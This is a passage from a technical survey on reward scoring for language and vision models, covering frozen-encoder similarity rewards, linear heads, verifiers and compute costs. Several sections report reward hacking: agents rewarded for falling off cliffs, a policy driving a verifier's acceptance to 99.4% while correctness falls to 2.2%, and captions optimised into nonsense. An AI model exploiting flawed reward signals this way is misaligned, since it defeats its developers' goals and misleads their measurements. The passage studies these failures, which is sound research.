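| Code comprehension | 71.7% | 63.7% | 62.4% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 80.8% | 77.8% | 73.8% |

On a sixth task, tracking coin flips, SWIFT and the further-trained Eurus-7B performed almost equally well. SWIFT leads on most of these tests despite having fewer than 0.3 million weights for the first two of the three language models and about that many for the third. Its lead can't be explained by an ability to recognise hard problems, because all the candidates it chooses among answer the same question. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B solved 47.2% of problems with a single attempt, 62.6% when SWIFT chose among 64 attempts, and 53.4% when the best conventional reward model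 did.

Two differences make this an imperfect test of frozen against trained encoders. SWIFT uses the internal states of the model that wrote the solution, while Eurus-7B has to detect reasoning errors from the text alone. The two also use different training losses. A direct test would fine-tune the model that wrote the solutions into a reward model using the same labels, but Guo and colleagues did not include one. Their results still show that a head can extract a good deal of information about correctness from hidden states not adapted for judging.

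SWIFT doesn't need the hidden states from every layer. With Llama-3.1-8B, using only 4 of the 33 sets lowered its average on the three mathematics tests from 74.6% to 74.5%. The choice of layer matters more when the head uses only one.

### A caption and its altered copy

Both earlier approaches need a person or a program to label the answers. Li, Fan and colleagues create labelled pairs by adding errors to good answers. They take a human-written image caption and change a fact in it. In their example, "two brown horses beside a red fence" becomes "two brown horses beside a blue fence". The original counts as the better answer. Both captions have the same length, author and style, so a head can't learn to separate them by any of these.

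In the set of 15,000 pairs that they used for most tests, 65% of the rejected captions come from such substitutions of colours, numbers, sizes or positions. The others contain the end of another image's caption, have some sentences reordered or missing, or belong to another image altogether. The encoder is Qwen3-VL, a family of open vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Its weights stay fixed, and the score of an answer $y$ to a prompt $q$ about an image $x$ is

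$$s(x,q,y)=w\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t\in y}h_t^{(N-k)}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $h_t^{(N-k)}$ is the hidden state at token $t$, $k$ layers below the top of an $N$-layer network. Training changes only $w$, using the Bradley–Terry loss on batches of eight pairs and comparing every original caption in the batch with all eight altered ones.

A linear head can often detect a single changed word from the average of the hidden states over all tokens. On the smallest encoder, it identified the altered caption in 82% of new pairs with one substitution and 97% of those with three. The captions have about 200 tokens, so if the edit affected only the hidden state of "blue", the average would move by about a two-hundredth of that change. But the hidden states of later tokens can also change, because they depend on the earlier text. Training on pairs with more substitutions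 made this task easier but didn't make the head noticeably better at judging real answers.

The choice of encoder layer matters more than any training setting. The best layer was 4 below the top for the model with 2 billion parameters, 6 below for 4 billion, and 12 below for 8 and 32 billion. With the 4-billion model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy by 5.8 points on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench (correctness, general preference, knowledge, mathematics and coding). Choosing among 540 combinations of learning rate and other settings changed the result by 0.03 points.

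The 5.8-point gain may be slightly too high, because Li, Fan and colleagues chose the layer using that benchmark. On VL-RewardBench, which they didn't use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points overall and 7.4 points on pairs that test for hallucination, meaning statements that the image doesn't support. Lower layers work better, plausibly because the last layers prepare the prediction of the next word, for which the truth of the whole caption matters less.

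They compared the head on the largest encoder with GPT-4o as a judge:

| Benchmark | Head on the 32B encoder | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 72.4% | 65.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 73.3% | 72.8% |
| MMRB2 | 59.9% | 59.7% |

Only the 6.6-point lead on VL-RewardBench is too large to be explained by chance. That lead also depends on the benchmark's composition, since 749 of its 1,247 pairs test for hallucination, the kind of error the head was trained on. The head gets 81.0% of those pairs right and 66.3% of the reasoning pairs, but on the general pairs it does no better than guessing, at 47.5%.

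The 32-billion-parameter model is a stronger baseline than GPT-4o. When prompted to compare two answers and write a verdict, with no further training, it scored 64.6% on MMRB2, 4.7 points more than the linear head trained on its hidden states. The frozen model therefore contains more information about quality than the head extracts. However, prompting requires the model to generate text for both orders of the two answers, while the head needs one pass over each answer.

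### Similar benchmark scores and different choices

Because the encoder is fixed, the training pairs determine what the head learns, but a benchmark's overall score may not show how heads trained on different pairs differ. Li, Fan and colleagues sorted their altered captions by how much the alteration lowered the image's CLIP similarity, then trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two heads scored 60.3% and 59.7% across the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. The first head scored 6.4 points higher on hallucination (78.4% against 72.0%) but 6.6 points lower on reasoning.

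When all the rejected captions came from other images, a model learned to separate the training pairs with 99% accuracy but did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained model's likelihoods. This fits the theoretical point that models learn topic association from such pairs. The researchers had fine-tuned the language part of the model along with the head in that run, so updating the encoder didn't make up for unhelpful comparisons.

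A good benchmark score doesn't guarantee good choices in best-of-n. The next test used 500 difficult questions about photographs, with 16 answers to each from a Qwen3-VL model. The untrained alternative ranks answers by likelihood, the probability that the 2-billion-parameter model assigns to their wording.

| Method of choosing | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
|---|---|---|
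| Random | 67.2% | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 73.6% | 66.8% |
| Likelihood, no training | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Head on the 2B encoder | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| Head on the 8B encoder | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| At least one correct answer | 94.0% | 88.4% |

The larger model often repeated the same wrong answer, so majority vote gained little. On that model's answers, the head on the 2B encoder beat the vote by 10.8 points and the untrained likelihood beat it by 9.2, a difference that could be due to chance. On VL-RewardBench, the same likelihood method is 56.9% accurate, about 10 points below the head. The head on the 8B encoder is at least 5 points better than the one on the 2B encoder on the five benchmark categories, but 3.6 points worse at choosing among the 8B model's answers.

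The heads trained on altered copies did not help with image captions. When they chose among 16 captions, the share that mentioned an absent object was about the same as when the model wrote its most probable caption, although the 16 usually included one without that error. In a further test, the heads scored a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but the gap was small compared with the spread of scores among the model's own captions. This suggests that a head can detect a planted error without being able to identify the most accurate of 16 different captions.

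Training pairs from the model's own outputs worked better. Li, Fan and colleagues used simple programs to check the sampled answers and captions, then trained the same linear head on 3,462 pairs, each with one success and one failure. Using this head to choose captions, instead of taking the most probable one, lowered the share that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points. The program that labelled the captions also measured the improvement, so the result covers only absent objects. The gain was 4.1 points on captions left out of the training. On VL-RewardBench, the head's accuracy was only 61.5%, lower than that of the heads it had beaten at choosing captions.

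SWIFT is also trained on a model's own right and wrong answers, which may explain part of its success. For both scorers, the labels match the task of choosing among one particular model's outputs.

One experiment offers a rare direct comparison between heads trained this way and CLIP similarity without a trained head. An image generator made 12 pictures for each of 160 difficult prompts, and a program checked their objects, counts, colours and positions. A randomly chosen picture passed 76.5% of the time. Choosing by CLIP similarity raised the pass rate by 3.0 points, a head trained on pictures of altered prompts raised it by 2.5, and a head trained on the generator's own successes and failures raised it by 5.4. With only 160 prompts, the last head's 2.4-point lead over CLIP could easily be due to chance.

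### What frozen features contain and what they lack

A frozen encoder can hold information about whether a caption gives the right colour or number even when a fixed similarity score barely reflects it. In Li, Fan and colleagues' pairs, altering the caption lowered the median CLIP similarity with the image only from 0.303 to 0.294, partly because CLIP cuts off long texts and in 43% of pairs the alteration came after the cut. Qwen3-VL is also a larger and newer encoder than CLIP. But the same pattern appeared within CLIP itself in the image experiments, where changing only the text anchors recovered most of the gain from preference training. Hidden states can also hold information about whether a solution is correct that a fixed similarity score barely reflects, at least when they come from the model that wrote the solution.

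Broader preferences are harder to extract with a head. Li, Fan and colleagues repeated their training with 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a collection of model answers ranked by other models. The better and worse answers in a pair can differ in many ways at once. The table shows the results for the 2-billion-parameter encoder, with accuracy on new pairs of the same kind as the training pairs in the third column.

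| Training pairs | What was trained | New pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | Five categories only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered captions | head | 92% | 68.2% | 58.4% |
| RLAIF-V | head | 55.1% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| RLAIF-V | head and language model | 63.7% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

Training the encoder along with the head on the ranked answers recovers 11 points on Multimodal RewardBench. The result roughly matches that of the frozen encoder with altered captions, and is 3 points higher on the five categories. The head trained on RLAIF-V could barely predict new pairs from the same collection, so the mismatch between training and test was only part of the problem. No single direction in the frozen features seems to capture what makes one of these answers better than another.

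That doesn't quite prove that the encoder had to change. The RLAIF-V answers were shorter, so the head learned from fewer than half as many tokens, and nobody tried a nonlinear head on these pairs. In the experiment with dog images, a small nonlinear network closed most of the gap between a linear head and an adapted encoder. The 32-billion-parameter model's success when it wrote out its judgments also shows that frozen weights can support better comparisons than an average of hidden states allows. The 11 points are best understood as an upper limit on the gain that required updating the encoder in this case.

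A linear head can also be trained to judge harmlessness. Huo and colleagues froze several language models and trained a linear classifier on the final vector of each to separate harmful from harmless answers. The classifier was 80.4% accurate with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 90.9% accurate with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, a reward model that other developers had built from the same model using a large amount of preference data. When the classifier also had to recognise a middle category of slightly harmful answers, its accuracy was 75.6% and 87.3% respectively. Preference training evidently made the distinction easier for a linear head to find, but the size of the effect is uncertain because one sentence in the paper describes the baseline models as trained on preferences too.

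The same benchmark has labels for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities, but its results on these are less informative. For example, several unrelated models score exactly 82.2% on verbosity, probably because their classifiers give every answer the more common label.

This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, whose heads did about as well as a trained encoder on harmlessness but worse on helpfulness. The amount of data may explain the difference. Sun and colleagues trained their encoder on at most 10,000 pairs, and in Tao and colleagues' experiment, full fine-tuning was clearly better only once the training set had grown. Fine-tuning may need many examples to strengthen a distinction that is faint in the frozen features, and with fewer examples a head on the original features does just as well.

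## Where similarity rewards fail

A similarity reward uses an encoder's features as they are, so a small but decisive difference in meaning can be outweighed by differences in wording, length and topic. A trained head can strengthen a distinction that is faint in those features.

### A changed fact with an unchanged topic

Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but keeps its topic and almost all of its words. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) measured how well eight text encoders detect this change. The sentences come from STSB, a collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original's embedding was closer to that of its negation or that of its partner.

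| How similar people judged the partner (0 to 1) | Cases in which the negation was closer |
|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 99.3% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 51.6% |
| 0.8–1 | 22.8% |

Even compared with a close paraphrase, the negation was closer to the original text almost a quarter of the time. For example, one headline suggests that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity. Under the encoder gte-base, the headline's cosine similarity was 0.82 with a paraphrase and 0.94 with its negation. If the reward were similarity to that headline, a policy would get a higher reward for contradicting it than for rephrasing it.

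Negation can affect similarity even less in long sentences. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a 44-word sentence about research grants and a copy with the words "very well" added. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of the two raises it to 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found a similar problem when it compared sentences with a reference answer. The reference's negation was the second closest, behind only the language model's own conclusion.

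Cao also tried to repair the encoders without changing their weights. The method uses triples of a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation. For each dimension $k$ of the embedding, it averages how much that dimension adds to the paraphrase's lead over the negation, then scales the averages so that the largest is 1. If $v_k$ is the result, the dimension gets the weight

$$w_k=\frac{e^{a v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a v_j}}$$

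where $a$ sets the strength of the correction. At $a=2$, a dimension with $v_k=1$ gets 7.4 times the weight of one with $v_k=0$. The method uses no gradient descent, but labels determine the weights, as they do in a centroid verifier.

Reweighting with 200 labelled examples raised the eight encoders' average accuracy from 59.2% to 73.7% on SemAntoNeg, a harder test that combines negations with antonyms and where guessing gives 33%. A thousand examples added only another 1.4 points. Weights learned from the simple negations in STSB raised accuracy on the same test by just 2.4 points, so the labelled examples apparently need to resemble the errors they are meant to correct. On STSB, reweighting raised accuracy by 4.7 points, and the cosines' correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point.

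Using a bigger encoder is a less dependable fix. The seven-billion-parameter gte-Qwen2-7B scored 81.8% on SemAntoNeg without any reweighting, but SFR-Embedding-2_R, which also builds on a seven-billion-parameter model, scored 58.5%, slightly below the average of the eight much smaller encoders. The encoder can also be trained on negations before it is frozen. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) did this using a loss that moves a sentence's embedding away from that of its negation. The new encoder's cosine similarities had a rank correlation of 0.72 with quality ratings on a test set built around negation.

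Embedding models have even more trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The correct answer's embedding should be closer to the question's, but across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, it was closer only 54% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

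Encoders built from large language models averaged 56% accuracy, and older designs averaged 51%. The best single result was 74.2%, on numbers such as 0.8, while accuracy on four-digit integers averaged exactly 50%. Fin-E5, an encoder further trained on financial text, was not clearly better than the model it came from.

This test is harder than the comparison a similarity reward usually requires, because the encoder has to relate 20% to "over 15%". When the anchor is a reference answer, the encoder only has to detect whether two numbers match. In another experiment, closer to that case, Deng and colleagues wrote the same sentence about a shareholding with every number from 1 to 1,000 and compared neighbouring versions. The cosine similarities clustered near one, much more than when they embedded the numbers alone.

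GRPO could magnify a small gap in cosine similarity between a correct and a wrong answer if the answers differed in nothing else, but real answers also differ in wording. Suppose a wrong number lowers the cosine similarity to the reference answer by 0.002 and a harmless change of phrasing lowers it by 0.02. A correct answer phrased differently from the reference then gets a lower reward than a wrong answer that uses the reference's wording.

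In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) tested whether similarity to a source document can detect false answers. The score combined embedding similarity with two related measures, and Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the false answers. Sinha compared this method with a prompted language model, GPT-4o-mini.

| Method and source of the false answers | False answers caught | Correct answers wrongly flagged |
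|---|---|---|
| Similarity, answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| Similarity, errors that ChatGPT made | 94.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini, errors that ChatGPT made | 67.0% | 7% |

Similarity separates the swapped answers perfectly because they concern a different question. The method fails completely on ChatGPT's errors, which stay on topic. Embedding similarity alone did no better, even with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Lowering the threshold's target didn't help either. The method then caught 80.6% of the false answers but also flagged 90.2% of the correct ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

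GPT-4o-mini missed a third of the errors, so its 7% is not directly comparable with the similarity score's 100%. Sinha estimates that at a similar catch rate, the similarity score would still flag about 78% of correct answers. To catch factual errors, adding a separate check by a model that can compare the claims is therefore much better than using a stronger embedding. But the experiment only measured detection, and a policy in training might learn to get errors past the checker too.

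### Word order, relations and counts

Image-text encoders have a similar problem with the way words combine. *Winoground* (2022) tests this with sets of two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, like "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". The model has to match each caption to its image. An encoder that ignored word order, like the word vectors in NetHack, could not tell the captions apart. The models tested fell far short of what the benchmark's creators had hoped for, although the task is trivial for people.

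A low score on Winoground can reflect more than trouble with word order. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) cites an argument that some of its examples also need complex reasoning or contain unusual images. In its own tests, the same paper found image-text models weak on relations, attributes and shuffled captions. It also cites earlier work in which image-text models trained on unordered lists of words instead of captions classified images nearly as well as usual. This helps explain the weakness, since matching images with captions evidently gives an encoder little need to learn word order.

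As a remedy, the paper proposes training encoders on hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ only slightly from the right one. Li, Fan and colleagues applied the same idea with altered captions and a frozen encoder. Their linear head usually detected a single changed detail, so a trained head can correct some of these errors if the encoder is good enough.

A 2026 analysis of negation in this family of encoders shows how a similarity score can waste information that the embedding holds. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the embedding of "X" from that of "not X" and calls the difference $\Delta$. For an image with embedding $e$ and a text encoder $g$,

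$$e\cdot g(\text{not }X)=e\cdot g(X)+e\cdot\Delta$$

The difference between the embeddings of "not X" and "X" is about 31% as long as the embedding of "X", and it points in a similar direction for different concepts. On average, adding it lowers the similarity score by 0.017 for images that contain X and raises it by 0.008 for images that don't. These changes are in the right direction but small. Suppose an image with a dog has a similarity of 0.27 to "a dog" and an image without one has 0.20. Their similarities to "not a dog" would then be 0.253 and 0.208, so the image with the dog would still be the better match.

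A score that uses $\Delta$ alone ranks an image without the concept above one with it 70% of the time. The paper therefore attributes the failure to how the similarity formula uses the embedding. A different formula or a trained head could fix this, but more anchors of the same kind wouldn't.

There is less evidence on counts and positions. Li, Fan and colleagues found that choosing among generated pictures with either CLIP similarity or a trained head raised the pass rate, but they checked objects, counts, colours and positions together, so the pass rate doesn't measure counting separately.

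### Rewarding what only looks like success

A similarity reward can produce false positives during training, giving the agent reward for something it has not done. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied these errors in three games: Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure; Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game; and a Minigrid task that involves visiting objects in order. An expert wrote step-by-step instructions for each game, and the agent earned extra reward when its behaviour had a high cosine similarity to the current instruction.

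Huang and colleagues tried two versions of the reward. Pixl2R uses only the current image, while ELLM− uses the change over the agent's recent steps. The team fine-tuned the encoders, CLIP and X-CLIP (a related model for video), on expert recordings from the games, so these rewards are not frozen in the strict sense.

Huang and colleagues tested what cosine similarity measures by reversing recordings, negating instructions, and swapping two steps or leaving one out. The recordings and instructions no longer matched, but their scores stayed high. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned reward for falling off cliffs. The first four rows of the table compare the unmodified rewards, and the last two add BiMI, the repair Huang and colleagues propose. DEIR rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar situations and uses no text.

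| Reward in addition to the game's own | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM− with BiMI, plus DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

Both similarity rewards did worse than no extra reward in all three games, though only marginally for ELLM− in Montezuma.

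A false positive can do more damage than a missed success. For example, an agent might earn 1 for reaching a key ten steps away and 0.1 for reaching a ledge two steps away in another direction, because the ledge looks like the place in the instruction. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the key is worth 0.349 at the start and the ledge 0.081, so an agent that knew about both would choose the key. But an untrained agent moves almost at random. If it reaches the key in one attempt in 1,000 and the ledge in one in five, the key contributes an average of 0.00035 per attempt and the ledge 0.0162, or 46 times as much. Early training therefore pushes the agent towards the ledge, which leaves it fewer chances to find the key.

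If the ledge earns nothing and the reward misses half of the successes with the key, the key's average contribution drops to 0.00017. Learning is slower, but all the reward still encourages the intended behavior.

Huang and colleagues give a formal version of this argument. If the extra reward never overestimates how valuable a state is, an existing theorem limits how much it can bias the agent. A false positive does overestimate the state's value, because the agent still has to go back and do the step it skipped. The theorem then no longer guarantees the limit, but this doesn't prove that the agent will do worse.

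They also tested false negatives and false positives separately, starting from a reward based on the true subgoals. For false negatives, they removed the reward for some subgoals. For false positives, they kept every subgoal reward and added a one-time reward of 0.1 at wrong locations covering a given share of the map. False positives lowered the final score more, but the comparison is uneven because a given percentage of the map contains many more places than the same percentage of the subgoals.

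BiMI, the repair, pays once per instruction and only above a threshold:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf 1[s\ge \hat q]-p,\;0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the similarity, and $\hat q$ is a threshold calculated from recordings of correct behaviour. The first term is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalty $p$ is the share of time steps in which the previous version of the policy reached the threshold for this instruction. Reaching the threshold therefore gives a reward of 0.95 for an instruction that the agent seems to fulfil 5% of the time, and 0.20 for one it seems to fulfil 80% of the time.

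BiMI makes the similarity reward less harmful, but useful in only one of the three games. In Minigrid, BiMI's threshold alone raised Pixl2R's score from 12.4 to 31.2, and the full formula raised it to 37.5. But DEIR alone scores 55.5 there, and adding the BiMI similarity reward to it gains almost nothing. In Crafter, every version repaired with BiMI still scores below an agent with no extra reward. Combining BiMI with DEIR clearly beats DEIR alone only in Montezuma's Revenge.

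### One anchor and the loss of variety

An open question usually has many good answers, and a single anchor can be close to only some of them. Averaging the embeddings of several good answers creates another problem. If two good answers have unit-length embeddings with a cosine of $c$ between them, each has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ with their average. At $c=0.2$, each good answer scores 0.77, while a bland mixture of the two could score up to 1. A developer can avoid this by keeping the anchors separate and scoring each response against the closest one.

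Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, used this approach to train a model to write posts about news articles for Bluesky, a social network. They scored past posts by the reposts, replies and likes they received compared with the author's usual level, then rescaled the scores to weights between 0 and 1. The reward for a new post $y$ is

$$R(y)=\max_{y'}\big[\cos(e_y,e_{y'})\,w(y')\big]$$

where $y'$ runs over the past posts and $w(y')$ is the weight. A cosine of 0.5 with the most successful post is worth more than a cosine of 0.8 with a post of weight 0.6. The encoder is a small frozen model, MiniLM, and the policy is Qwen2.5-0.5B, which wrote eight posts per article.

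In the first training run, which lasted 347 steps, the posts were diverse for the first 80 steps and had become similar by step 100. After that, all eight posts in a group were identical and consisted of little more than the article's title and link. Krishnan and Evans print the rewards of one group from each of the first two stages. In these two examples, the average reward stayed at 0.36 as the posts became less varied, while the standard deviation of the rewards fell from 0.072 to 0.013 and the best reward fell from 0.48 to 0.38.

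Krishnan and Evans suggest that the policy settled on identical posts as a safe output because they produce no gradient. This better explains why the policy kept producing them than why it started, since zero advantages neither raise nor lower an output's probability. Their other explanation, the penalties, is more convincing. The reward subtracted points for echoing the prompt, repetition and other faults. These deductions could exceed the points for similarity, and a plain title and link avoided most of them. The collapse is therefore not clear evidence against similarity by itself, but it shows that many anchors are not enough to preserve variety, because the formula doesn't require different outputs to approach different anchors.

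The fixes had side effects. After Krishnan and Evans added a penalty for posts that resembled each other, the model began to repeat phrases within a post. When they applied several penalties at once, it started to output its own instructions. They then cut the penalties by 60–75%. They also added a short stage of training on more challenging articles, which brought back some detail and a livelier tone.

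Krishnan and Evans's example of the improvement also contains a factual error. The article's headline is about DoorDash buying Deliveroo, but the improved post describes DoorDash as "getting a big offer from Deliveroo". The untrained model had made the same mistake. The post gets the companies and the price right but reverses the companies' roles, the kind of error that similarity to past posts can't be expected to correct. Krishnan and Evans left a full evaluation to later work and report no matching run with a trained reward model.

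### When training pushes the score too far

A scorer's errors matter more as the policy finds outputs that exploit them. The clearest example for a frozen encoder comes from *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022). A captioning model first learned to imitate human captions, then trained with CLIP's similarity between image and caption as the reward. In the table, CIDEr measures word overlap with human captions. The last two columns show the share of background details the captions mention and how often a search using the caption ranks the right image first.

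| Training | CLIP cosine | CIDEr | Background details | Image found first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.303 | 110.3 | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.344 | 11.2 | 20.8% | 42.5% |
| CLIP similarity and grammar score | 0.317 | 71.0 | 21.8% | 35.8% |

Training on similarity made the captions more informative but damaged their language. One caption describes planes outside a terminal and ends with "motion position area motionn". Part of the fall in CIDEr is harmless, because a caption loses points for details that the human captions leave out, but the examples also contain obvious nonsense.

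Adding a small trained network to the reward repaired much of the damage. The researchers scrambled human captions by repeating, removing and shuffling words, then trained a two-layer head on CLIP's text embedding to recognise the intact ones. They fine-tuned the text encoder at the same time and kept the image encoder fixed. When the reward included the head's score, people preferred the new captions to those of the imitation model by 49.0% to 41.8%. Nobody asked people to rate captions from the model trained on CLIP similarity alone, so the effect of the overoptimisation on human preference is unknown.

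Trained reward models also fail when a model is optimized against them. The image generator trained on ImageReward, for example, got worse with each round. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against a verifier that accepts or rejects answers raised acceptance from 69.5% to 99.4% after only 320 sampled responses, while correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern. Before training, more than half of the responses the verifier accepted were already wrong, or about 39% of all responses, so the experiment shows how fast GRPO can spread an existing exploit.

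*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similarity reward and a reward model failing in the same project. The policy wrote critiques of answers and was rewarded in part for their similarity to human critiques, as judged by a prompted language model rather than by embeddings. When the reward counted only how many of the human points a critique covered, the policy wrote far too many points. A balanced measure that also penalised extra points worked for longer, but eventually the policy repeated the same critique over and over. The similarity reward kept rising while the reward for the final judgement fell. The researchers saw the same behaviour when they replaced the similarity reward with a reward model, MetaRM. To address this in the similarity reward, they had the judge check for repetition first.

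The two kinds of reward differ in where the highest score lies. When the anchor is a reference answer, an exact copy earns the maximum cosine of 1. If the reference is good, a policy that copies it is dull but not absurd. CLIP similarity has no such safe maximum. The anchor is an image, no caption gets near a cosine of 1, and the highest-scoring string of words need not be a sentence. A reward model without a reference also has no known best output. Overoptimising CLIP similarity may therefore resemble overoptimising a reward model more than overoptimising similarity to a good reference text.

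The BERTScore experiment comes closest to a direct comparison on text. The policy trained on the reward model padded its answers, while BERTScore made the smaller policy's answers more like poor references. A fair test would train one policy on each reward, stop both at the same distance from the original model, and have people rate the outputs at several points during training.

Some safeguards depend on the kind of scorer. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes GARDO, a method for image generators that penalises images when the reward model's score is uncertain and adds a reward for variety within the batch. The variety reward would work equally well with a cosine. The penalty would need another measure of uncertainty, such as disagreement between several encoders, because a single cosine doesn't include an error estimate.

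## What each option costs

With a frozen encoder, developers don't have to collect labels or train a model, but someone still has to supply the anchors and run the encoder on every output. The table compares the four grades of training on these requirements. The scoring column gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to score the 1,024 answers in one training step.

| Scorer | Labels | Training the scorer | Operations to score one step | Anchors |
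|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to an anchor | none | none | $2.3\times10^{13}$ with 22 million parameters, $1.5\times10^{14}$ with 150 million | usually one per prompt for text, one per task for robots |
| Averages of labelled examples | 20,000 solutions for CLUE | one pass over the examples | almost none if the program saves hidden states while the model writes | two averages for all prompts |
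| Trained head on a frozen encoder | no human preferences for altered captions, 48,000 checked solutions for SWIFT | seconds, once the embeddings exist | $2.0\times10^{15}$ with 2 billion parameters, almost none with saved hidden states | none |
| Fully fine-tuned reward model | 80,000 pairs for Skywork, over 2.4 million for InternLM2 | GPU-hours or more | $8.2\times10^{15}$ with 8 billion parameters | none, except for models like POLAR and PrefBERT |

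### One training step

Suppose that a policy writes 8 answers to each of 128 prompts, with 500 tokens per answer. That makes 512,000 tokens. A network performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. An 8-billion-parameter reward model therefore needs

$$2\times(8\times10^{9})\times512{,}000\approx8.2\times10^{15}$$

operations to score the step. A policy with 7 billion parameters needs two operations per parameter and token to write the answers and about six more to learn from them, because the backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward pass. That comes to $2.9\times10^{16}$ operations. For a scorer with $R$ parameters and a policy with $P$, the share of the step spent on scoring is

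$$\frac{2R}{2R+8P}=\frac{R}{R+4P}$$

| Scorer | Policy | Share spent on scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 7 billion | 0.1% |
| 150 million | 7 billion | 0.5% |
| 8 billion | 7 billion | 22% |
| 27 billion | 7 billion | 49% |
| 8 billion | 1.5 billion | 57% |
| 8 billion | 32 billion | 6% |

Removing the 8-billion-parameter scorer from the example with a 7-billion-parameter policy reduces the operations by at most about 22%. The reduction is much larger when a small policy is paired with a large reward model, and hardly noticeable for a 32-billion-parameter policy. In best-of-n, where the policy doesn't learn, the scorer's share of the operations rises to $R/(R+P)$, where $R$ and $P$ are the parameter counts of the scorer and the policy. In the example, that is 53%.

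The estimate leaves out the prompts, the references and the extra computation that attention needs in long texts. It also counts operations rather than time. A policy writes one token after another, which uses a GPU inefficiently, while a scorer can process a whole answer at once, so the saving in time is probably smaller than 22%. Many GRPO runs also include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which requires a frozen copy of that model to process every answer. Including this copy lowers the 8-billion-parameter scorer's share to 19%.

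Memory can matter more than the number of operations. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter reward model take up 16 gigabytes, while those of a 150-million-parameter encoder take up 0.3 gigabytes. Chang and colleagues trained policies with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model but not with the 27-billion-parameter one, because they lacked the computing resources.

Word overlap needs no neural network. Chang and colleagues say that BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than the 8-billion-parameter reward model. For a single answer, they timed the fastest BLEU program at 0.0008 seconds and the reward model at 0.0393. The BLEU program they used in training took 0.0048 seconds, so it was only about 8 times faster than the reward model. Scoring answers in batches would probably narrow the gap further. The 27-billion-parameter model took less than twice as long as the 8-billion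 one, which suggests that scoring one answer at a time leaves much of the GPU idle.

With a trained head, the encoder's size determines how much compute scoring takes. The linear head of Li, Fan and colleagues has only a few thousand weights on their largest encoder, but running that 32-billion-parameter encoder in full would take $3.3\times10^{16}$ operations per step, more than the 7-billion-parameter policy needs for generation and training. Their head uses a layer 12 below the top of the 64-layer encoder, so a program could stop there and save almost a fifth of the encoder's compute.

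Sun and colleagues point out that a language model already computes embeddings of its answers while writing them. A head can score those embeddings without a second large network, which suits best-of-n sampling. The policy's embeddings drift during reinforcement learning, but the frozen copy of the model used for the penalty could supply stable ones with almost no extra computation in runs that already include it.

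A reward can also change the cost of a run by encouraging longer or shorter answers. For example, the policy that learned to pad its answers under a conventional reward model generates about four times as much text as the one trained with BERTScore. Conventional reward models don't always lead to longer answers, though. Chang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B averaged 554 tokens after training with a reward model and 686 after training with BLEU.

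### Labels and training

The number of labels used to train a reward model varies widely. Skywork's and InternLM2's datasets are both much smaller than that of WorldPM-72B, a reward model from the developers of Qwen. According to Dou and colleagues, WorldPM-72B was trained on about 15 million pairs from public forums and another 100,000 from an existing preference dataset. More labels don't guarantee a better reward model, since Skywork's larger model predicted preferences more accurately than InternLM2's.

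Dou and colleagues say POLAR's 150,000 ranked sets are far fewer labels than conventional reward models need, and their comparison lists about 40 million samples for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. But they give a figure of 80,000 pairs when describing the same model. The larger number may be for a different version. If 80,000 is correct, POLAR needed almost twice as many labelled examples as Skywork, and each required people to rank three answers instead of two.

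The larger expense was POLAR's pretraining:

| Run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pretraining POLAR-1.8B | 18,240 |
| Pretraining POLAR-7B | 159,600 |
| Fine-tuning POLAR-7B on human rankings | 8 |
| Training one policy with 7 or 8 billion parameters | 1,536 |

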